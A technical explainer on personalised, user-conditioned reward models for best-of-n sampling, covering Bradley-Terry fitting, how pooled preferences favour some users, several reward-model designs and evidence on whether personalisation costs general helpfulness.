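# Personalised reward models for best-of-n sampling: personal fit and general helpfulness

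## What best-of-n selection is, and what a user-conditioned reward model adds

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The language model drafts several responses to a request, a second model (the reward model) gives each draft a score meant to reflect how good people would find it, and the user sees only the highest-scoring draft. A user-conditioned reward model also bases its scores on information about the user, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have, so two people who send the same request can receive different drafts. The worry is that this selects answers that users like more but that help them less.

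Two users, Mara and Tom, ask, "My knee hurts when I run. What should I do?" Mara wants only a five-line plan for this week. Tom wants to know what is going on inside the knee and why rest would help, and he will work out the plan himself. Each would find the other's ideal answer irritating, but both need advice that is correct, addresses running and knees, and mentions that a swollen or locking knee needs a doctor. A response's personal fit is how well it meets the wishes of the particular user. Its general helpfulness is how well it meets criteria that apply to every user, such as correctness, relevance and safety. A five-line plan can fit Mara very well and still be a bad answer if it doesn't mention when to see a doctor.

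### Preference pairs and the shared reward model

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the responses of 21 language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One response names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second. Almost nothing about this pair is a matter of taste, whereas the choice between a knee plan and a knee explanation is almost entirely one. The training data records both kinds of judgement in the same format, without labels to distinguish them.

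The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring response a to response b, given prompt x, depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. To fit the model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. This means maximising the sum of log sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt would change nothing. Raw scores therefore mean little across prompts, as Jacobson,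 Xie and Frazier (2026) point out in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*. For example, a knee answer that scores 4.1 is not necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 2.7. This isn't a problem for best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

A shared reward model comes from one such fit to many people's pairs. Suppose 100 people compare a knee plan with an equally correct knee explanation. Sixty are like Mara and pick the plan, and forty are like Tom and pick the explanation. Write d for the plan's lead in score. The fit maximises 60 log sigmoid(d) + 40 log sigmoid(−d), which happens when sigmoid(d) = 0.6, or d ≈ 0.41. This lead accurately describes how the group split, but best-of-n selection picks the higher-scoring answer however small its lead, so the plan wins every time and forty people get the answer they turned down. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in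 *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, make the same point with a split of 51 to 49. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy all the time, while alternating between the two answers in proportion to their support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

Pooling does not always favour the majority's first choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit on pooled data ranks responses by their Borda count, meaning the average share of comparisons that a response wins. (The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs and a scoring function of any shape.) Suppose the example has a third response, a muddled explanation. Mara's sixty rank the plan first, the clear explanation second and the muddled one last. Tom's forty rank the clear explanation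 first, the muddled one second and the plan last. The plan wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the other responses, for an average of 60%. The clear explanation wins 40% against the plan and 100% against the muddled one, for an average of 70%. The shared reward model therefore ranks the clear explanation first, even though sixty of the hundred people prefer the plan. Which group loses out depends partly on which other responses are in the data.

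Pairwise comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers come mostly from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the pooled score comes to penalise mentions of it. The mention is only a small nuisance to the majority, but it may decide whether a poorer student can afford college. They also prove that when the chooser's identity is missing, no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. Knowing the user would not reveal how strongly people feel either, but a system that answers each person separately no longer has to weigh Mara's benefit against Tom's.

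How much personalisation can help depends on how much users disagree. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a majority vote agrees with each individual user. For the five busiest annotators in a dataset of Reddit summaries, agreement ranged from 81% to 87%, which leaves little room for personalisation to improve on the majority vote. For eight simulated users it ranged from 33% to 93%, so the majority vote was worse than chance for at least one of them. The simulated users were reward models, and real people may well disagree less neatly. Still, the Reddit results suggest that not every task has users whose preferences differ sharply from the majority's.

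### Replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y, u)

Best-of-n takes a prompt x and draws n responses y1, …, yn independently from a fixed language model. These n responses are the candidate pool. With a shared reward model, the system returns

arg max over i of r(x, yi)

which is simply the response with the highest score. Larger pools give higher expected scores, with diminishing returns and a growing bill, as Jacobson and colleagues note. To personalise the choice, replace the score with one that takes a further input:

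arg max over i of r(x, yi, u)

Here u is the profile, the information the system has about the user, such as past questions, past choices, a written persona or a learned vector. Conditioning the reward model on u can change which candidate is selected, but not the pool of candidates or the language model.

Barreto and colleagues describe the gain as a change in the rules of a game. At first, the player must choose a response before learning which user will receive it. The best strategy is to choose the response most users prefer, which satisfies 60% of users in the knee example. If the rules change so that the player sees the user first, the player can satisfy every user. In general, giving each user their best option yields an average score at least as high as giving everyone the option with the best average score. The two scores are equal when everyone agrees. Barreto and colleagues note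 that a reward model that ignores users is often the better choice in that case, because it needs less data.

The 100% also assumes that the profile is right. If the reward model misclassifies 20% of users, it satisfies the other 80%. At a 40% error rate it does no better than ignoring the profile, and above that it does worse. This threshold depends on the population: with 90 Maras and 10 Toms, it falls to 10%. A weak personal signal is therefore most useful where opinion is evenly split, and using it can satisfy substantially fewer users than ignoring it where most users agree.

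Because the language model is unchanged, selection can only return something the model would have written anyway. If none of the drafts explains what happens inside the knee, Tom won't get his explanation, however good the scorer is. Selection also can't produce a kind of bad answer that the model never writes, but it can make a rare one more common. Suppose one draft in sixteen is a short plan without the warning about the doctor. A user who gets a single random draft sees such a plan one time in sixteen. A user whose reward model has learned little beyond "short is good" could see one almost whenever it is in the pool.

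Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) argue in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* that the pools do contain well-fitting answers. On nine datasets where the user had written a reference text, they drew up to 64 responses per prompt and picked the one with the highest word overlap with that text, which was also the evaluation measure. The overlap was still rising at 64 responses. The best of four general-purpose reward models captured at most 23% of the available gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets, even though its input included the user's profile. Ma and colleagues conclude that the generator is good enough and the bottleneck is selection. However, the maximum of any noisy measure rises as the pool grows, so part of the rise is lucky overlap that no selector could foresee. The failure of the general reward models is harder to explain this way, since Ma and colleagues' own small ranker,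 which they trained on other pools from the same generator, did keep improving with pool size.

Other ways to personalise intervene earlier. Fine-tuning per user changes the language model's weights, so the model can learn to write things it would not have written before, but each person needs a training run and a separate set of parameters. Putting the profile in the prompt needs no training, but it changes what the model writes and so changes the pool of drafts. It combines easily with selection, and the generator in Ma and colleagues' experiments already had the profile in its prompt. Token-level steering applies the reward during generation. In Ma and colleagues' version, when the generator's prediction of the next token is uncertain, the system shifts the odds towards tokens that should raise the user's score. This requires one draft instead of n, and on two of their three task types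 it did about as well as picking from two to four drafts. However, the resulting text is no longer an unaltered sample from the model. Best-of-n leaves every draft unchanged, so any loss of quality comes from the choice of draft and is easier to trace by comparing the chosen draft with the rejected ones.

### Two readings of "without sacrificing general helpfulness"

The question is whether replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y, u) gives people responses with better personal fit without sacrificing general helpfulness. Let H be the average general helpfulness of the responses users see, as rated by a judge (a person, model or measure separate from the reward model used for selection). H(single) is the value for one unselected sample, H(shared) for best-of-n with a shared reward model, and H(personal) for best-of-n with a user-conditioned one. Sacrificing helpfulness could mean that H(personal) is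 lower than H(single) or that it is lower than H(shared).

- The single-sample reading asks that H(personal) be at least H(single).
- The shared-selection reading asks that H(personal) be at least H(shared).

The shared-selection reading is stricter whenever H(shared) is above H(single). Suppose the judge scores out of ten and gives 6.0 to the single sample, 7.0 to shared selection and 6.4 to personal selection. From these scores, one paper could truthfully report that personal selection improved general helpfulness by 0.4 points, and another that it lost 60% of the gain from shared selection.

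*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses both baselines in a best-of-8 experiment on 1,000 held-out prompts, with two separate reward models as judges. It reports a new method's gain over a baseline reward model, divided by that baseline's own gain over a random pick. The experiment did not involve personalisation, but the ratio works well there too. In the example above, it is (6.4 − 7.0) / (7.0 − 6.0) = −0.6, which is much harder to misread than "+0.4".

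*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyses the win rate of best-of-n, the probability that its response beats a single fresh response from the same language model, where 0.5 means no improvement. A high win rate is informative only when the judge is not the reward model that selected the response. If the same reward model does both, best-of-n wins with probability n / (n + 1), barring ties, because the best of n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be any of them. That is 80% at n = 4 and 94% at n = 16, even if the scores are unrelated to quality.

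For most purposes the shared-selection reading seems right, because anyone who runs a user-conditioned reward model already generates n drafts and could use a shared reward model to choose among them instead. The single-sample reading suits a team whose product currently shows users the first draft and who want to know whether switching would make responses worse.

Under the stricter reading, there is room for personal choice only when drafts tie or nearly tie in helpfulness, or when the shared reward model makes mistakes. If that model measured general helpfulness perfectly, its pick would be the most helpful draft in the pool, and a different pick could at best tie with it. Some evidence suggests that near-ties are common. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), groups of three annotators judged responses to 107 prompts. For 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of the three found more than one response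 acceptable, and for 19.6% only one response passed. Acceptable is a lower bar than equally good, and 107 prompts is a small sample, but the figures fit the knee example, where a sound plan and a sound explanation can both be fine answers. On prompts with only one acceptable response, a personal pick that differs from everyone else's is less helpful.

Dong and colleagues call the loss in general ability that comes with personalisation the "personalization tax". They measured it by testing whether the reward model still ranked benchmark pairs for chat quality, reasoning and safety correctly. This does not measure H, which concerns the response that reaches the user. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a learned reward from the unknown ground truth it stands in for. When the reward depends on the user, there are two such unknowns: what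 Tom wants, and what makes an answer about knees sound for anybody. Tom's past choices carry some information about both, since he would presumably also reject a wrong explanation if he noticed the error.

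## Building a reward model that takes the user into account

The formula r(x, y, u) does not specify what the profile u consists of or how the reward model uses it. The five main designs differ mostly in what the system stores for each user, which also determines how much work and feedback a new user requires.

| Design | Stored for each user | To add a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model | A full set of model weights | Train another model |
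| User embedding | A vector learned in training | Use a generic vector, or train a new one |
| Latent variable | A few answered comparisons | Run an encoder over them |
| Reward features | One weight per feature | Fit the weights, keeping the features fixed |
| Generative reward model | Past choices and stated wishes, as text | Put the text in the prompt |

### A separate model for each user

The most direct design fits one reward model to Mara's comparisons and another to Tom's. The two share only the pretrained model they start from, so Tom's tastes can't distort Mara's scores. However, storage and training compute grow with the number of users. Barreto and colleagues used a reward model with 2 billion parameters, which takes up about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Separate copies for their 500 simulated users would take up 2 terabytes, and they considered training all 500 infeasible.

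Lack of data is probably a bigger obstacle than storage. Mara's reward model would have to learn from her comparisons alone that wrong answers are worse than right ones, and she may have made only thirty, few of them involving a wrong answer. The other designs learn what people have in common from everyone's data and use Mara's comparisons only to learn what is particular to her.

One compromise that takes little compute is to train a shared reward model and refit only its final layer for each user. Barreto and colleagues tried this with ten comparisons per user. Ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher, was 62.9%, against 62.6% for the shared model without refitting. They conclude that a model trained without distinguishing between people doesn't learn the features on which people differ. However, the final layer had 1,024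 weights, and ten comparisons are very few for fitting that many, whatever features the model has learned.

### A learned vector for each user

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, describe an early design in which all users share one reward model and each user has an embedding, a vector learned along with the model. In the simplest version, user i has the embedding e_i = e_0 + o_i, where e_0 is common to everyone and o_i is that user's offset. The system can either put the embedding in front of the text, as if it were a few extra words, or use it as the final layer, so that the score is the inner product of the embedding and the model's internal representation of the prompt and response. For large numbers of users, Li and colleagues also propose building each embedding as a weighted mix of K shared vectors, which reduces the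 storage per user to K numbers.

Training minimises a loss with two terms. If user u preferred response a to response b, the loss for that comparison is

−[α log sigmoid(r(x, a, u) − r(x, b, u)) + (1 − α) log sigmoid(r(x, a, u0) − r(x, b, u0))]

where u0 is an empty profile and α is between 0 and 1. Each comparison therefore counts twice, once as Mara's choice and once as the choice of an anonymous person. With α = 0 this is ordinary shared training, and with α = 1 the model learns only about known users. A new user starts with the generic vector e_0, and the system can add a written description if the user provides one. Anything more personal requires collecting comparisons from the new user and training an offset on them.

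The user-agnostic term directly trains only the score for the empty profile. It affects Mara's scores indirectly, through the parameters and the vector e_0 that all users share. If Mara's comparisons push her offset towards very short answers, the term does nothing to prevent this, so it is not a safeguard for general helpfulness.

Li and colleagues mention best-of-n as a use for such a reward model, but in their experiments they applied the same two-term loss to the language model itself, using direct preference optimisation. This method trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model still implies a score for each response, based on how much more likely training made it. In one experiment, they replaced the real choices of ten annotators of Reddit summaries with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always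 preferred the shorter. With α = 0.5, the implied scores ranked 91% of these annotators' pairs correctly, against 59% for a model trained without user information. For the three who preferred shorter summaries, the figures were 94% and 25%. For annotators outside the training data, both models ranked about 55% of pairs correctly.

Raising α to 1 increased accuracy on the known annotators slightly, to 93.5%, but accuracy on new ones fluctuated wildly during training, so the user-agnostic term seems useful mainly for new users. The experiment used far more feedback than most products could collect. The ten annotators supplied 23,299 comparisons, or about 2,300 each.

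For the three simulated annotators who preferred short summaries, the trained language model produced empty responses. Li and colleagues count this as correct because these annotators always prefer the shorter response, but an empty summary helps nobody. Best-of-n sampling could at worst pick the shortest draft in the pool, though the learned preference would be just as extreme.

### A latent variable computed from past choices

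Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, needs no training for new users. Instead of learning a vector for each person, it learns an encoder that computes one from a few of the person's choices. It works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a vector.
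2. The encoder takes the user's past comparisons in this form, with the user's choice marked in each, and combines them.
3. It outputs a probability distribution over a latent variable z, which stands for whatever explains the user's choices.
4. A small network receives a value of z and the vector of a new response, and returns the score r(x, y, z).

The encoder and the scoring network train together, on comparisons grouped by annotator. The objective to maximise is

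E[log sigmoid(r(x, a, z) − r(x, b, z))] − KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z))

where the expectation is over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution q. The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The KL term measures how far q has moved from p(z), a starting distribution that is the same for everyone. Moving away from it has a cost, which better predictions have to make up for, so a user whose choices are uninformative stays close to the start.

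In Poddar and colleagues' language experiments, a new user answers two to eight comparisons from a fixed list. They simulated users from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses on several qualities. With one user who chose by helpfulness and one who chose by honesty, VPL built on GPT-2, a small language model, ranked responses with 74.8% accuracy, against 49.8% for a shared reward model. With four users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The shared model scored low largely because Poddar and colleagues deliberately removed the pairs on which all users agreed. VPL still beat the shared model when they reversed a quarter of the user's answers, and matched it when they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user.

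As Barreto and colleagues point out, the simulated users in the test were the same ones as in training. The results therefore show only that the encoder can recognise a familiar type of user from a few answers, not that it can place someone with a new combination of tastes, and later results are discouraging. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested VPL on the recorded choices of real people, using a benchmark that draws on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, VPL ranked 58.1% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 58.3% of the PRISM pairs correctly. A reward model trained on pooled data from the same sources, without any user information, ranked 67.2% and 63.3% correctly. VPL was a baseline for Zhang and colleagues' own method, and they may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors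 would have, but the nine-point gap on Chatbot Arena is still large.

Two of Poddar and colleagues' other findings matter beyond VPL. First, the scores for different values of z can have very different scales. This causes problems when a system adds the personal score to another score, though not when it only picks the best draft for a single user. If Mara's scores range over 50 points and Tom's over half a point, a safety score that ranges over 5 will hardly affect Mara's results but will dominate Tom's. To fix this, they replace the raw score with the average probability that the response beats a sample of other responses, which always lies between 0 and 1. Second, the choice of questions matters. In a simulated control task, asking the comparisons expected to reveal most about z achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

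### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues split the reward model into features that everyone shares and weights that belong to one user:

r(x, y, u) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_ud φ_d(x, y)

Each φ_k measures one quality of the response, and w_uk is how much user u values that quality. Suppose there are three features for the knee question: brevity, depth of explanation, and whether the answer mentions when to see a doctor. Let Mara's weights be (2, 0.5, 1) and Tom's (0.5, 2, 1).

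| Response | Brevity | Explanation | Doctor | Mara's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.85 | 1.65 |
| Explanation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.85 | 2.90 |
| Plan without the warning | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.05 | 0.70 |

The plan scores 1.0 higher than the explanation for Mara and 1.25 lower for Tom. Both prefer the complete plan to the one without the warning because they give some weight to the third feature.

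That weight has to be learned from data, and Mara's data may not be enough to learn it. The fit depends only on differences between the two responses in a pair. If the two answers in each pair Mara has compared either both mention the doctor or both leave the doctor out, the difference in the third feature is always zero, and her choices give no information about its weight. A fit that starts from zero will leave it at zero. The complete plan then scores 1.85 and the plan without the warning scores 2.05, so best-of-n picks the worse answer for Mara, even though she never objected to warnings. Starting the fit from the average weights of other users would avoid this mistake.

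In practice, the features are learned rather than named in advance. Barreto and colleagues replace the reward model's single output with d outputs and train these together with a weight vector for each annotator in the data. Beyond ordinary preference data, this requires only an anonymous label showing which comparisons came from the same person. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the weights, which is a logistic regression on the feature differences. The problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Li and colleagues' version with the embedding as the final layer has the same formula, but Barreto and colleagues concentrate on people outside the training data.

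A model with too few features can't represent people's differences, while one with too many starts to behave like a separate reward model for each annotator. The number of annotators also matters. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between the error in training and the error on the whole population. If the number of annotators is fixed, part of this bound remains however many comparisons each one makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled person.

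To find out how much feedback a new user has to give, one study simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The reward model didn't have access to these properties and learned 32 features of its own from the choices of 60 such people. Its ranking accuracy on 500 new users was 54.8% after one comparison, 58.9% after five, 70.5% after ten, 76.6% after 30 and 79.0% after 90. The shared reward model scored 62.6%, so a user who had answered only five questions would have been better off without personalisation. This threshold probably depends on the population, since real users may have simpler tastes than 13 independent likes and dislikes, and may agree with each other more.

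Barreto and colleagues also tested whether the adapted reward model selects better responses. For each test prompt, they collected 20 candidates from each of the language models Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. The shared reward model and the personal one, adapted with 30 comparisons, each picked a response from the first n of these 40 candidates. They then compared the two picks using the simulated user's true scoring rule. The personal reward model won more often than the shared one, and its share of wins grew with n.

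This is evidence that ranking accuracy can carry over to selection, because the judge was separate from the reward model and the candidates came from different language models than the training responses. But the experiment measured only personal fit. The judge was a rule about properties like length and adverbs, which Barreto and colleagues chose to be neither good nor bad in themselves. A response could win by having the right number of adverbs even if it answered the question incorrectly, so the experiment can't show whether general helpfulness fell relative to shared selection.

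*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, which also represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions. PReF needs ten responses from a new user, and in a human evaluation its outputs won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default outputs. Barreto and colleagues say PReF has the same architecture as their model, with more work put into stable training and choosing which questions to ask. They say LoRe (Bose and colleagues, 2025) has this architecture too. PAL, a related method from 2024, describes each user as a mixture of prototypical points in a space of preferences. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, PAL did about as badly as VPL, scoring 57.3% on Chatbot Arena and 56.7% on PRISM.

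### Writing out the criteria before scoring

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment and ends it with scores. It can take a user's profile as ordinary text, so the simplest way to personalise it is to paste the user's past choices into the prompt, but this does not work very well. Barreto and colleagues gave ten past choices to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and both predicted their simulated users' preferences about as well as a coin flip. Those models date from 2024, and the simulated users chose answers by counting adverbs, which few real people do. On real users, Zhang and colleagues found that past choices raised the accuracy of an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge from 56.4% to 58.5% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.0% to 56.2% on PRISM. Both results are still well below those of the trained reward model that ignores the user.

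SynthesizeMe, a 2025 method by Ryan and colleagues, uses a language model to propose explanations for the user's past choices, condense them into a persona, and select the most informative past examples. The persona and examples then form a prompt for a judge or a trained reward model. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison at 8 billion parameters, the trained version scored 69.8% on Chatbot Arena, 2.6 points above the baseline reward model without user information. On PRISM it scored 62.8%, 0.4 points below the same baseline.

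Zhang and colleagues object that SynthesizeMe writes one persona per user for all occasions, although the same person may want brevity while driving and expressive answers at other times. Their P-GenRM writes a new persona for each request. It uses the request, three of the user's past choices, any stated wishes, and the candidate responses to describe what this user probably wants in this situation. It then turns the description into weighted criteria and scores each candidate on them.

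Training has three stages:

1. OpenAI's o3 model writes example assessments from users' past choices and stated wishes. Zhang and colleagues filter these and fine-tune P-GenRM on the rest.
2. In reinforcement learning, P-GenRM no longer sees the stated wishes and has to infer them from past choices. It earns 1 point for scoring the preferred response higher, and up to 0.5 points depending on how well its assessment covers the hidden wishes, according to another language model.
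3. A final round adds more and more pairs that are hard to tell apart, and rewards only the correct result.

All three stages contribute. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 56.4% before training to 66.8%, 71.1% and 72.7% after the successive stages.

Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods. This matches their method's average lead, in percentage points, over the trained version of SynthesizeMe across the two datasets and two model sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters). Its average lead over the reward model without user information is about 3.1 points. The PRISM results are more precise, with standard errors below 1 point, compared with around 2 points on Chatbot Arena.

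They get about 3 points more by spending additional computation on each request. This uses a grouping of users that they prepare in advance. They turn P-GenRM's descriptions of users' preferences into vectors, cluster them into 50 groups, and adjust the centre of each group so that it helps predict its members' choices. When Tom sends a request, the system finds his nearest group and the n users in it who resemble him most. P-GenRM then writes m assessments based on Tom's own past choices, and one based on the past choices of each similar user. The final score of a candidate is

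(average of the m scores from Tom's profile) + (average of the n scores from similar users' profiles)

If Tom's three past choices were all about cooking, a reward model can learn little from them about how he likes medical advice. Someone with similar tastes may have chosen between medical answers before, and the model can use that person's choices to help predict Tom's.

With m = 16 and n = 8, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 68.1% on PRISM. Much of this gain comes from averaging repeated assessments of the same user, since 32 assessments from the user's own profile and none from similar users gave 75.6% and 67.7%. Including similar users gave slightly higher accuracy with only 24 assessments. But with eight similar users and no assessments from the user's own profile, accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%, below the reward model without user information.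 Combining sixteen similar users with sixteen assessments from the user's own profile was also worse than using eight similar users, and no better than leaving out the extra computation.

An advantage of this design is that people can read the criteria. Zhang and colleagues publish two sets of criteria for one PRISM user. For a music recommendation, P-GenRM gave helpfulness a weight of 30, factual correctness 20, and safety and tone 5. For a question about moral responsibility, safety again got 5 out of 100, and the written reason was that the user had not raised any safety concerns. This is the same problem as Mara's missing weight for the doctor's warning, because how much safety counts depends on whether the user has brought it up. The error is visible in the written criteria, but it would be hard to spot in a vector of 32 numbers.

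### What decides the choice

The amount of feedback per user rules out some designs. A separate model is realistic only for a few users with a lot of data, and the individual embeddings in Li and colleagues' summary experiment used about 2,300 comparisons each. Reward features became useful at around ten comparisons, and P-GenRM at three. With one past choice per user, P-GenRM scored 59.8% on Chatbot Arena, and with two it scored 64.6%, both below the 67.2% of the reward model without user information. With three it reached 72.7%, and a fourth made no difference. The thresholds of ten and three come from very different users and can't be compared directly, but both suggest using the shared score until a user has given enough feedback, and testing how much is enough for the product in question.

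A user's written wishes can help before the user has compared any responses. Zhang and colleagues measured how much different kinds of user information improved o3's accuracy on a sample of PRISM. Accuracy was 62.4% without user information, 63.3% with demographic details, 64.0% with a persona inferred from the user's past choices, and 64.2% with the user's written instructions for the chatbot. Combining the persona and the instructions with the user's own ratings of what matters raised it to 66.2%. Stated wishes and past choices therefore seem to provide partly different information.

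Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on PRISM, this time about generated responses. They compared two language models that received users' written descriptions, only one of which had also learned user embeddings. GPT-4o, playing the part of each user, judged the model with embeddings at least as good in 62% to 66% of cases, depending on the version. This evidence is weaker than it looks because ties counted as wins for both models and the comparison used only 76 samples from 20 users.

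The compute needed for scoring matters more for best-of-n than for ranking a single pair, because the system scores n drafts for every request. With reward features, one pass through the model per draft produces the features, and the personal part is an inner product of 32 numbers. VPL adds a small network and an occasional run of the encoder. A generative reward model has to write a page of text before scoring. On eight A100 processors, P-GenRM took 14 minutes to assess the Chatbot Arena test set, and 23 minutes with the additional assessments. Zhang and colleagues consider this modest, and it is faster than SynthesizeMe with a 70-billion-parameter model, which took 90 minutes. But they list having to write an assessment as a limitation compared with reward models that output a number directly. The test set also has only two responses per request, whereas best-of-16 has sixteen.

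The designs also expose different things about the user. A persona in plain text may reveal someone's health or politics to anyone who can read the database, although the user can also read and correct it. Anyone who has both a user's weight vector and the feature model can predict which of two responses that user would prefer, even though the vector looks more anonymous than a persona. However, fitting a few dozen weights takes little computing power, and Barreto and colleagues suggest doing it locally, which might let the user's comparisons stay on their device. P-GenRM instead needs a central store of many people's past choices, because it uses the choices of similar users to answer each person's requests.

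## Checking that the reward model still judges general quality

Fitting a reward model to Mara's choices can make it worse at telling a correct knee plan from a wrong one. Best-of-n then gives her worse answers, even though the language model writes the same drafts as before. Suppose 4 of 16 drafts contain a mistake. A reward model that can detect mistakes will almost always return one of the other 12. If it loses this ability and its scores are unrelated to mistakes, it returns a faulty draft a quarter of the time, as a random pick would. Losing this ability alone therefore removes the gain from shared selection. Selection becomes worse than showing a single sample only when the reward model gives higher scores for a trait that is more common in faulty drafts, such as brevity when the short plans leave out seeing a doctor.

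### How personal data does the damage

One cause is too little data. If the answers Mara chose were all shorter, more confident and freer of caveats than the ones she rejected, we can't tell from her choices which of these qualities she cared about. A reward model that learns "no caveats" fits them as well as one that learns "short". In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested small reward models that read the user's past choices in the prompt. On one simulated dataset, such a model predicted 97% of the choices in its training data but only 53% of new ones, where guessing gives 50%. They suspect that the model relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before.

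Fine-tuning can also overwrite what the model learned in earlier training, because it changes parameters that general judgement depends on. If no personal pair involves unsafe medical advice, for example, the loss doesn't rise when the model gets worse at recognising it. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) discusses this problem in language models, where fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety behaviour from earlier training. Most reward models are built from language models, so they are probably vulnerable too.

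More personal data may not help, because the two responses in each pair may be about equally accurate. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a test set in *Personalized RewardBench*. For each question, a language model wrote one response that followed the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators gave the two sets of responses similar marks for factual accuracy, above 4.9 and about 4.6 out of 5, but very different marks for meeting the personal criteria, about 4.9 and 1.5. Such pairs are good for measuring personal fit, but a reward model could rank them all correctly without being able to recognise a false statement.

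### Personal accuracy in the study by Dong and colleagues

Dong and colleagues measured both what personalisation gains and what it costs in general judgement. For the gains, they compared eight approaches, using LLaMA-2-7B (a language model from 2023) as the base for the reward models they trained. They used three datasets:

- P-SOUPS has 53,000 comparisons from six simulated users with opposing wishes about expertise, amount of information and style.
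- TL;DR has 179,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from five human annotators.
- Personal-LLM has 333,000 comparisons from eight simulated users, each of which is an existing reward model.

The table gives the percentage ranking accuracy on the users' own choices with the largest training sets (100,000 comparisons for Personal-LLM, 35,000 for TL;DR and 50,000 for P-SOUPS). Group preference optimisation (GPO) is a small network that takes a user's past comparisons as vectors and predicts the next choice.

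| Approach | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62 | 65 | 51 |
| Shared reward model | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| Shared model with a user ID in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 50 |
| Language model with three similar past choices in the prompt | 51 | 49 | 48 |
| VPL | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| GPO | 81 | 59 | 51 |
| Separate model for each user | 86 | 62 | 80 |
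| User embeddings (Li and colleagues' method) | 88 | 68 | 86 |

User embeddings did best on all three datasets, beating the shared reward model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR. But they need plenty of data. With 1,000 comparisons from P-SOUPS, they scored 55%, while separate models scored 74%.

Dong and colleagues explain the different gains by the "room for personalisation", the gap between the accuracy of a model that ignores users and the highest accuracy that the users' own consistency allows. Simulated users always choose the same way, so their ceiling is 100%. People contradict themselves, and Dong and colleagues guess that human consistency is at most 0.9, by analogy with the reliability of survey answers. TL;DR annotators agree with the majority vote 81% to 87% of the time, so a ceiling of 90% would leave only 3 to 9 points to gain from knowing the annotator.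 The shared reward model scored just 64% on TL;DR, so most of its errors came from failing to predict even the majority. A better shared model would therefore help those annotators more than personalisation would.

Counting disagreements is a less reliable guide to how much a dataset benefits from personalisation. In 98% of P-SOUPS pairs, 27% of TL;DR pairs and 16% of Personal-LLM pairs, at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority. By this measure, TL;DR should benefit more than Personal-LLM, but it benefited much less. Counting pairs with any disagreement gives the right order (100% for P-SOUPS, 87% for Personal-LLM and 49% for TL;DR), although three datasets are too few to confidently prefer one measure.

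For new users in Personal-LLM, GPO reached 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, which equals the average of separate models trained on each user's full data. Fine-tuning the shared model on the new user's comparisons gave 71% with 30 and 72% with 300, slightly worse than the 74% it scored without fine-tuning. Using the model of the most similar known user gave 73% to 75%. If a product has only a few dozen choices per user, fine-tuning the whole reward model on them therefore looks like a poor idea, even before anyone measures general quality.

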